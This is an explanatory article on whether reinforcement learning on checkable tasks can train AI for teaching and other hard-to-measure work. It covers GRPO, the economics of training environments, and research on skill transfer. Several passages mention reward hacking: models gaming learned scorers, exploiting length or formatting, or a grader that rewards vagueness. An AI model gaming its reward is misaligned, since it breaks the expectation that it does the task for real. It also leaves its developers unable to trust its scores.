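# Can reinforcement learning in checkable task environments train AI for jobs whose success is hard to measure?

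## How the training works, and why programming came first

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the 2010s, researchers used RL to build programs that matched or beat people at Atari games and Go. Since 2024, AI companies have applied it on a large scale to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The clearest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked.

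Much paid work has no such check. A teacher may wait months to learn whether a unit on fractions worked, and two colleagues who watched the same lesson may disagree about how it went. Following one round of training on a task where everything goes smoothly helps show why this method is hard to apply to a job like teaching.

### One round of training

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe how a model is usually trained on a task such as fixing a bug. The model works inside an environment, which contains a copy of a software project that fails some of its tests, plus the tools to read, edit and run the code. The task consists of an instruction to fix the bug and a grader, in this case a program that runs the tests once the model has finished. If they pass, the attempt earns a reward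 of 1, and otherwise 0. A training program then uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, without ever showing the model a correct fix.

A bare 1 or 0 is not yet much to train on. A pass on a bug that the model nearly always fixes is no news, while a pass on one that it nearly always misses is worth a lot. The most common remedy is to compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task. This method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempts the same bug several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to its group, its "advantage":

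advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation for k passes in G attempts is √(k(G − k))/G, which gives √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Each pass scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The training applies an attempt's score to every token (word fragment) in it, so everything in a passing attempt, including useless detours, becomes somewhat more likely, and everything in a failed attempt becomes somewhat less likely. The useful part stands out only over many attempts. Other terms in the formula limit the size of each update and keep the model close to an earlier version of itself.

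The same arithmetic for other results of eight attempts:

| Attempts that pass | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so the weights don't change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is exactly the factor that scales the update. The update is therefore scaled up most when half the attempts pass, and is zero when the group is unanimous, meaning that all pass or all fail. From recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of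 groups of eight would be unanimous. If the model fixes a bug one time in twenty, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power).

Trainers deal with this in two ways. One is to draw more attempts per prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually runs with far more than earlier methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The other, which *DAPO* (2025) proposes, is to discard the unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Both still require tasks of the right difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at first, and one suggested retiring a task when the success rate reaches around 70%.

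Researchers still disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops this step because it weights questions unequally according to their difficulty. Without it, the passes in the example would score +0.75 and the failures −0.25, and groups with mostly passes or mostly failures would count for less relative to evenly split ones. None of these variants is specific to programming. The formula accepts whatever numbers the grader supplies, whether for a bug fix or a lesson on fractions, so the difficulty of extending the method lies almost entirely in the grading.

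### What a test suite offers

Training can require millions of graded attempts, which would be expensive to have people check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. A person who spent one minute grading each attempt would need about 44 working years. The policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that with human graders, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to check, and harder tasks need graders who are harder to find. With automatic grading, computing power sets the limit instead.

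The speed of checking also matters, and automatic checks in programming can be slow. A test suite may take twenty minutes to run. DeepSeek-AI reported that its model had improved little on software engineering, as opposed to short competition problems, because each attempt took so long to evaluate that the company had done little RL on such tasks.

Tests are also repeatable. A trainer can restore the project to the same starting state repeatedly, and the same code will normally get the same result. Finally, tests can check something close to what the user wants. If a user reports that an export function drops the last row of a table, a test can check whether the exported table includes that row.

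Even in programming, however, the reward leaves out part of what a good engineer cares about. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees remarked that many solutions will pass the unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of the code), but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. If one of the two passing attempts above repairs the faulty line and the other duplicates the whole function with the fault removed, both score +1.73. The second makes the code harder to maintain, yet the training makes solutions like it more likely.

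It is tempting to conclude that the method suits questions with a definite answer. Toner argues that this is the wrong line to draw. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right version, and yet a check of the constraints is easy. The poem would suit this training better than the chemistry. (Checking the constraints does not, of course, establish that the poem is any good.)

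### From human preferences to tests to simulated offices

RL on language models began with human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against the second model's scores. OpenAI developed InstructGPT this way in 2022. RLHF works for any subject on which people can express a preference, which makes it attractive for a job like teaching. Its weakness is the second model, which, as Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, can learn to reward incidental features of the data, such as length or formatting, that the language model can then exploit.

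Verifiable rewards replace the scorer with an automatic check against a fixed standard, such as a unit test or a known answer. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) contrasts a learned judge with a program. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 and trained on mathematics and coding problems, made the approach widely known. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published training method. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

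Later models have surpassed those scores, but the report still shows how DeepSeek-AI used the two kinds of reward. For reasoning tasks, the company used no learned scorers because it had seen models game them. For general helpfulness, it had to use preference-based rewards, but it limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training risked reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended work. Rule-based rewards supported 10,400 steps, a clear practical advantage. The report names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

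Developers have since extended the method to office work. Barber and Denain found strong growth in tasks such as filing an expense report or building a pivot table inside imitations of commercial software, where a program can compare the finished file with a reference. Training has also grown in scale. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that the company trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on about 1.2 million attempts, using 21 different verifiers. *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a summary by the radio station WOWO of an article in *The Atlantic*, describes how elaborate the settings have become, with an invented pillow manufacturer that has payroll and office gossip, and an invented wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 documents. Investors are funding more of this work, and *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc,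 2026) reports on one start-up's funding round in October 2026.

A realistic work environment doesn't necessarily include a way to grade the work, and it can make even a checkable task much harder. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) cites a calendar environment in which agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% when they described it in ordinary language. A program could still check the resulting calendar, but often no program can do the same for a litigation chronology or an investment memo. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a company's report on training for finance, law and consulting, notes that coding has consistently made up the largest share of recent RL training, while most professional work is not verifiable. The company claims that training on such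 work anyway produced an average gain of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. The gain is modest and the company measured it itself, but it is some evidence that RL can help even where a program can't check the result.

### Four ways for success to be fuzzy

"Not verifiable" is too broad a label to help someone who has to build a grader. "Fuzzy success criteria" are standards that competent people can disagree about, or that can only be checked late or indirectly. The term covers four difficulties that need different remedies.

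Two experienced teachers who watch a model help a pupil with fractions may disagree about whether it gave the answer away too soon. If different people grade different attempts, some of the spread in scores within a group reflects who did the grading. GRPO can amplify this noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a judge gives four of eight equally good lessons 7.0 and the other four 7.1. The advantages are then −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 10, so the model gets a full-sized update in a random direction. Eight equally good bug fixes would all get the same score and produce no update.

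The result of a task may come late, which delays training because each update needs its rewards first. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps had waited for an end-of-term exam, the training would have lasted 10,400 terms. Toner's chemistry question has a milder version of this problem, even though it involves no disagreement among experts.

A result may have many causes. A pupil's progress, for example, depends on sleep, parents, other teachers and what the pupil already knew. Group comparison accounts for this in software because all eight attempts start from the same state, so differences in reward come from differences in the attempts. Teaching doesn't allow the same comparison, because a pupil can't be returned to their earlier state and taught the lesson again.

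Quality may also have many dimensions. A good explanation is correct, pitched at the right level and encouraging, and an attempt can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. The reward is a single number, so somebody has to decide how to weigh encouragement against correctness, or leave the weighting implicit in the data. Wolfe makes this criticism of RLHF, where one preference label covers every quality. Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, at least make the weights explicit.

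A job can have some of these difficulties without the others. Sales revenue is a single, undisputed number, but it arrives late and has many causes. Reviewers can inspect the design of a piece of code immediately, but they still argue over it and weigh several qualities against each other. Teaching has all four difficulties, so it is a demanding test for the method.

### Toner's two questions

In 2025 Toner argued that the prospects of this training depend on where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how far improvement in the graded areas will spread to other tasks. A favourable answer to either question would mean substantial progress in AI. If developers can grade lesson plans automatically, they can train models on lesson planning at full scale. If practice at debugging also makes a model better at finding the flaw in a pupil's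 reasoning, developers may hardly need to train it on teaching tasks directly.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing. And so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* presents an index, by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei, of how feasible it is to build an RL environment for each of almost 18,000 occupational tasks in the US economy. Chief executives, creative workers and microbiologists come out as relatively resistant. The result for microbiologists fits Toner's point about chemistry, because their questions often have definite answers that only an experiment can provide. The index is a forecast of feasibility, however, and does not show that a model trained in such an environment would do the job well.

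Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach some new areas, though only a small part of what people want from AI, and that skills would then spread well enough for small hand-made sets of tasks to cover the rest. By small she meant perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per area. She did not know whether one set would cover everything a personal assistant does, or whether booking a flight and scheduling a meeting would each need their own. The answer greatly affects the cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so a thousand tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million. An AI company can easily afford that for tutoring as a whole, but the total would keep growing if teaching fractions, giving essay feedback and calming a frustrated twelve-year-old each needed a thousand tasks of their own.

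## Splitting a job into tasks that can and cannot be checked

Anyone who commissions a thousand training tasks for a job first has to decide what people in that job actually do, and which parts of it a grader could score. "Teaching" is far too big to score as a whole. Marking a page of sums is not, and commenting on an essay may not be either. So the builder lists the job's tasks and asks five questions about each:

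1. Does the task leave a result that someone can observe?
2. How soon does the result appear?
3. Can an observer trace it to the worker, rather than to luck or to other people?
4. Can a trainer copy the setting and reset it for another attempt?
5. Do experts agree on what counts as good work?

Fixing a bug, as in the earlier example, does well on all five.

### Why ease of checking matters

The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Solving a sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, while checking a completed grid is trivial. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Sometimes checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits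 people would take years.

Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He considers a task verifiable when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and a trainer can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

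Wei's evidence is that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is good evidence that training works on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that it fails on other tasks, because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. Motivating a class, for example, has no well-known benchmark, so benchmark results can't show how much AI has improved at it. Wei's word "proportional" is also loose, since verifiability has no unit.

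Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar view from the history of computing. He argues that in the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether someone could write down the exact steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Today a trainer needs to know only how to recognise success, not the steps, so the question is whether an AI system can practise. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt).

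Wei's account doesn't include resetting as a condition. He treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment, which is right for sudoku but not for tutoring. A ten-question quiz can establish in minutes whether a pupil can now add fractions, but the trainer can't return the pupil to their earlier state, so there is still no environment. Neither writer lists attribution separately, though Wei's requirement that a check track quality covers part of it.

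Karpathy has since qualified his argument. His *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which he had a language model write from one of his talks and then read over, gives a rough formula that multiplies verifiability by three other factors: how much attention the AI companies gave the task in training, how much data covers it, and what it is worth economically. His example is chess, at which GPT-4 may have improved because its developers had put much more chess data into the training mix. Nobody has fitted the formula to data, but it is still a useful corrective to the five questions, because a school task could do well on all of them and still have to wait for a company willing to pay for it.

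### A teacher's tasks

The table applies the five questions to six things schoolteachers do. The entries are judgements, and an experienced teacher might dispute a few of them.

| Task | Observable result | How soon | Traceable to the teacher? | Can a trainer copy and reset the setting? | Do experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking arithmetic | Each mark is right or wrong | Seconds | Yes | Yes, it is a page of sums | Almost always |
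| Commenting on an essay | The comments; the pupil's next essay | At once; weeks | Comments yes, next essay partly | The essay yes, the pupil no | On errors, more than on advice |
| Planning a lesson | The plan; what the class learns | At once; days to months | Plan yes, learning partly | The brief yes, the class no | On gaps in the plan, less on its quality |
| Tutoring one pupil | The pupil's answers; later test results | Minutes; weeks | Partly | Only with a simulated student | Partly |
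| Keeping a class motivated | Attendance, effort, work handed in | Weeks to years | Weakly | No | Rarely |
| Speaking with a parent | What the parent says and later does | Minutes to months | Weakly | Only with a simulated parent | On accuracy and tone, less on the outcome |

Most rows contain some work that a program could check and some that it couldn't. A program can confirm that a comment on an essay quotes a sentence the pupil wrote, and that a word marked as misspelled is in fact misspelled. The benefit of the comment shows only in the pupil's next essay, if at all, and by then the pupil has had several more lessons that could also explain any improvement. Teachers also disagree about whether to correct every slip or to leave the spelling alone and discuss the argument.

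Suppose a pupil writes on an arithmetic worksheet that 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12. Any program can mark that wrong, since the answer is 7/8. A good teacher also notices that the pupil added the tops and added the bottoms, and so doesn't yet see a fraction as a single number. That diagnosis is harder to check than the answer. For tasks that are tedious to check, Wei suggests doing some of the work beforehand, as the setter of a mathematics contest does by writing an answer key. The builder of an environment could likewise have a program produce worksheets in which an imaginary pupil always adds tops and bottoms, and reward the model for naming that misconception. The builder would know the cause of each error, having put it there. But real worksheets have no such key, and a model might learn the program's dozen or so misconceptions without getting better at spotting the odd ones that children invent.

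A lesson plan is closer to Wei's diet example. A model can write a plan in under a minute, and a program could check millions of plans to see whether each covers the required topic, fits into fifty minutes and uses only equipment that the school owns. These checks don't establish that a class would learn anything from the lesson. If they were the whole reward, training would produce tidy, complete plans, which are useful to a teacher, but planning lessons well takes much more than that.

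The last three rows involve people's reactions. A tutor gets feedback within a minute or so, from the pupil's next answer. A parent's immediate reaction can be misleading. A teacher who has to explain that a child is falling behind may do it well and still leave the parent angry, so a grader that scored the parent's satisfaction at the end of the meeting would reward vagueness. Motivation is hard to attribute to one teacher, since a class can also lose interest because of a new timetable, a hot June or a popular pupil who decides that school is pointless.

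Money and effort can improve some of the answers in the table more than others. A builder can pay for answer keys, get experts to agree on written criteria, or replace the pupil with a simulation, but can't shorten a school year. A trainer who can't wait for the result has to reward something that can be measured earlier and hope it predicts the result.

### An accountant's tasks

Karpathy lists bookkeeping among the jobs that people in the 1980s could have predicted computers would change. Much of what accountants still do themselves involves working from incomplete paperwork, making estimates and dealing with clients.

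| Task | What a grader can check at once | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Matching bank payments to the ledger | Whether every payment has the right entry | Whether an invoice behind a payment is genuine |
| Preparing a tax return from a client's papers | Whether the figures agree with an expert's return | Whether the client left something out of the papers |
| Estimating how many customers won't pay | The arithmetic and the use of the accounting rules | Whether the estimate was right, for months |
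| Advising an owner on whether to borrow | The figures in the forecast | Whether the business did better than it would have without the loan |

The accountant's table looks much better than the teacher's, mainly because of the fourth question. Nearly everything an accountant works on is a file. A trainer can copy a ledger, a folder of receipts and a year of emails, let the model change them, and restore them for the next attempt, as with a software project. The remaining difficulties are getting facts from a client and waiting to see how a forecast turns out.

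### What companies are building for office work

That difference helps explain where the money has gone. One founder of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that AI labs focus on what is valuable and what they can quantify, and that office workflows are perfect on both counts. These workflows include making slides from a brief and updating customer records. The founder expected this kind of work to "explode" in 2026.

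Brendan Foody is chief executive of Mercor, which sells training data and environments to AI developers. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he divides such an environment into three parts. The "world" is the messages, documents and spreadsheets that would surround a real project. The "apps" are working copies of software such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365. The third part is the tasks.

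The apps vary widely in price. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, while one of their interviewees put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A single copy may support hundreds of tasks. If the $300,000 copy is used for 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Each task also has its own price, usually the $200 to $2,000 mentioned earlier and rarely as much as $20,000. Foody gives a wider range of $50 to $10,000. In Foody's example, an expert who earns $150 an hour spends ten hours on a task, so it costs $1,500 before the seller adds a margin. Two founders said that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

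A faulty task can waste much more money than it cost. Mechanize, another company in the business, estimates that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing power, which is twelve times the price of a $200 task. Faults are common. A researcher at one AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that sellers get an AI model to throw together a buggy imitation of a website, which is useless for training. Other interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them, and that one has to make sure the contractors aren't having a language model write the tasks.

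The minimum pass rate of 2–3% that the interviewees wanted serves partly to catch such faults. If a model never passes, the task may be very hard, or it may be impossible because a button on the copied website doesn't work. Some interviewees accepted just one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder would also accept a task that the model always fails if a second person had solved it without help. Failing all 64 attempts is only weak evidence that a task is impossible, because a model with a true pass rate of 2% has about a 27% chance of doing so (0.98^64). Someone who builds tasks for lesson planning can't use even this rough check unless they first decide what score counts as a pass.

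Most of the invention goes into the simulated worlds. The technology company Turing created Cirrus Sleep, the pillow manufacturer mentioned earlier. According to WOWO's summary of the article in *The Atlantic*, Cirrus's imaginary employees have salaries, performance reviews, workplace disputes and personal lives. The file for the simulated wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility includes Medicaid records, internal correspondence and a death certificate. The industry hires former lawyers, bankers and management consultants to write such material. For one of Mercor's legal environments, lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins sketched a case based on a project they had worked on and used AI models to help fill a data room (the shared folder of documents for a deal or dispute). One task is to compare the maximum total liability of an oil-tanker company with that of an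 energy company.

Besides protecting confidentiality, invented cases are easier to grade. A lawyer who invents a case can decide which clause limits the liability and which email admits the mistake, so the grader can check for both. A worksheet with a planted misconception can be graded the same way. This method works well for finding facts in documents, but less well for deciding whether the client should settle, because the author of a fictional lawsuit can't know how a real jury would have voted.

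Foody reports that training an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks, using about $500,000 of computing power, raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. He also says the gains carried over to tests without data rooms. These gains are large for the money, but the model still fell short on nearly three quarters of the legal measure. Foody did not say whether the tasks used to measure the score differed from those used in training.

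Foody also has a commercial interest in arguing that only human experts can write tasks beyond the reach of the best models, because Mercor sells such tasks. His host introduced Mercor as having grown from $1 billion to $2 billion in annualised revenue in about four months, and Foody was speaking to companies that might become customers. He said that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month, which would come to $100 million a month at his example price of $2,000 each. Barber and Denain's evidence has a milder form of this problem because many of their interviewees work for environment start-ups, although a researcher on the buying side confirmed the range of task prices. The labs' spending is better evidence than the sellers' forecasts, because the labs can see whether their models improve. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending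 over $1 billion on environments in the following year, though a spending plan shows only that a lab expects the training to work.

### What a list of checkable tasks leaves out

Dealing with other people is the most obvious omission. Foody asks people what share of their tasks involves others and says most answer 60 or 70%, whereas about 1% of AI evaluations measure such work. These are offhand estimates from someone who expects "virtual coworkers" to be one of the next big changes in training data. But the gap is plausible. Three of the teacher's six tasks take place face to face, and they are the hardest to check.

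The task list may also be wrong, especially if the employer writes it. Annie Joy Williams, who worked as an executive assistant for nearly two years, wrote in *The Atlantic* that nobody knew what assistants really did, including the bosses who might want to replace them. Newsbomb's *Ήξερα ποιος απολύεται, ποιος παίρνει προαγωγή*, a Greek report on her essay, gives examples: remembering faces and who has a history with whom, rescuing the boss from bores at dinner, and solving problems before anyone notices them. The better the assistant, the less the boss knows about the assistant's day. Someone building training tasks from the job description would produce calendar and expenses tasks, and a model could master all of them without learning the work the boss would miss if the assistant left.

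Using people's digital records instead of asking their managers only partly solves this. In *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟*, a column on workplaces that record everything for AI agents, Sarah O'Connor describes an Anthropic employee who was named in a months-old document about company merchandise. The agents kept sending this person requests for shirts and mugs, even though the employee's duties had since changed. O'Connor suspects that people will keep having private conversations whatever the company records, and that the agents' picture of the organisation will become less accurate. An environment built from a company's files would start with the same errors. A school's files, for example, might show that a pupil stopped doing homework in March but not why, because the reason came up only in a corridor conversation.

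Splitting a job also removes the connections between its parts. A teacher who marks thirty worksheets and finds that eleven pupils add the denominators when adding fractions will change the next day's lesson. If a model practises marking in one environment and planning in another, no reward depends on using what it found in the marking to plan the lesson. Longer tasks would help, and Foody expects them, as do the people Barber and Denain interviewed. Foody says that developers mostly don't yet train agents on work that takes more than ten hours, and that they need to start building tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Teaching one class for a school year is work on that scale, and each attempt at a simulated year would be correspondingly expensive.

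A simulated workplace can also teach bad habits. Employees at Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, and WOWO's report raises the worry that AI systems could absorb such norms. The risk depends on the grader as much as on the story. In an imaginary school where staff answer parents' emails at midnight, a model would learn to expect the same of real teachers only if the tasks rewarded it for going along with the practice, for example by scoring how quickly it got a colleague to reply.

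For tasks that no environment covers, a trainer can still use imitation. Barber and Denain note that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good examples, is more practical than RL when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. A school could, with permission, record skilled teachers' meetings with parents, and a developer could train a model on the transcripts without scoring anything. The model would learn what those teachers tend to say, but not which remark calmed the parent down, and it could not discover an approach that none of the teachers had tried. Karpathy counts imitation among the "weaker means" for this or a similar reason. Otherwise, he writes, the ability has to emerge by generalisation from whatever else the model has learned, "fingers crossed".

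## Whether training on code and mathematics is already enough

Training models on code and mathematics and hoping the skills transfer to other work may be a reasonable plan. If they transfer well enough, nobody has to define a reward for teaching. Toner left open in 2025 whether the skills transfer that far, and several groups have since tested it.

### Lambert's argument for transfer

Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued for optimism in *Why reasoning models will generalize*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects from when DeepSeek-R1 was new. RL on mathematics and code teaches a model to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. A language model works one token at a time, and a chain of thought lets it break a problem into small pieces and keep the partial results in the text it has already written. Lambert's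 one stated assumption is that this is a natural way for such models to reason, whatever the subject. He also argues, more practically, that the training teaches a model to use more computation on harder problems, which is useful almost everywhere.

He predicted that within about three years reasoning models would be superhuman at code and mathematics. He also expected them to beat ordinary models in many areas without automatic checks, though at a higher cost per answer, and thought there would be ample evidence by the end of 2025.

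His early examples suggested that training on code and mathematics might help with other tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had topped a leaderboard for creative writing and humour, and OpenAI had reported that its reasoning models could apply safety policies to unfamiliar kinds of request. But DeepSeek-AI had also trained R1 with preference-based rewards for general helpfulness, which could explain the good writing. OpenAI had used a language model to check its models' answers against the safety policies, so it had trained them on safety directly. To find out what mathematics or code contributes, researchers have to train a model on one subject alone and test it on others.

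### Training on one subject and testing on others

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models before and after RL on 16 benchmarks. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their developers had disclosed the RL data. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects that the RL had covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 across tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

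The training typically did not transfer to other subjects. The models lost an average of 3.19 points outside the subjects they had trained on, mostly because three of the 18 lost more than 23 points each. One gained 24, and the other fourteen lost about 0.3 points on average. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, so any single model's result is weak evidence.

Because these models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a single 1.5-billion-weight model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on questions from other fields that require knowledge. No copy improved significantly outside its own subject, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse at other subjects. When the researchers repeated the mathematics run on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics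 and 1.41 in other subjects, so a little transfer sometimes occurs.

Strangely, the third copy got better at mathematics but worse on the knowledge benchmarks, even though knowledge was supposed to be its own subject. Hu and colleagues suggest that fields such as law and finance have no common pattern of reasoning, so practice in one doesn't help with another. If so, a developer can't assume that RL on a broad mix of questions about education would make a better tutor. Some of the scores are hard to interpret, though. A finance model in the study fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would get about 33%, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the expected form both before and after training.

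Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, were more positive about RL. They tested over 20 open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. However, the models trained with RL consistently transferred their gains better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. To check the comparison, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems both ways. The RL version received rewards for correct final answers, while the fine-tuned version learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions.

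RL on mathematics alone raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, RL left the score almost unchanged (69.2% before, 70.0% after), while fine-tuning lowered it to 42.3%.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a "Transferability Index":

index = (average relative gain on the other benchmarks ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

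On four benchmarks that need little reasoning, the RL model's relative gains were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, an average of 0.52. Its average relative gain in mathematics was 1.76, so the index is about 29. Nearly 90% of the index comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The experiment is good evidence that RL on mathematics does little damage to a model's other abilities, but much weaker evidence that it improves those that don't involve reasoning.

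The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself, whether or not the method is RL. The fallback of imitating skilled teachers instead trains a model on transcripts of other people's lessons, so a developer who uses it should check afterwards that the model has kept its other skills, such as adding fractions.

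Some subjects seem to benefit from almost any training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models either on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects or on all 18,000 problems together. The table shows some of the gains for the 7-billion-weight model, in percentage points. "Tracing" means working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it.

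| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic puzzles | Tracing | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Training on logic puzzles helped with mathematics, but the reverse helped little. One type of logic puzzle, the zebra puzzle, requires working out who goes where from a list of clues. The model scored 4.1% on these puzzles before training and the same after training on mathematics or code, but 42.2% after training on logic. The 32-billion-weight model showed much the same pattern.

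Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, had already covered mathematics, code and science thoroughly. They suggest that RL on almost anything therefore brings out what the model knows about these subjects, while less familiar tasks require it to learn something new. They infer this from the pattern of gains and did not vary the pretraining to test it. If they are right, the prospects for teaching are mixed, because the web has many lesson plans and explanations of fractions but far fewer records of what a tutor said to a confused child and whether it helped.

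Harder training problems don't necessarily transfer better, either. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on the harder mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on a mathematics contest than when trained on the full range, but 9.2 points lower on a basic programming test.

### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all the tests so far have known answers, which makes them a poor guide to lesson planning or talking to parents. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer by also testing open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the prompts and the grader separately. The grader was either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model, the kind of learned scorer used in RLHF. They tested conversation with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers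 to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Grader | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | Answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

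Training on mathematics with an answer check produced a large gain in conversation, about 45% of the gain from chat training. But the model started without any training as an assistant, so part of the gain may come just from learning to give an orderly answer. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts was enough to reach 34.8%. More checkable questions didn't close the gap. A similar model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3%. The model trained on chat, however, did almost as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics.

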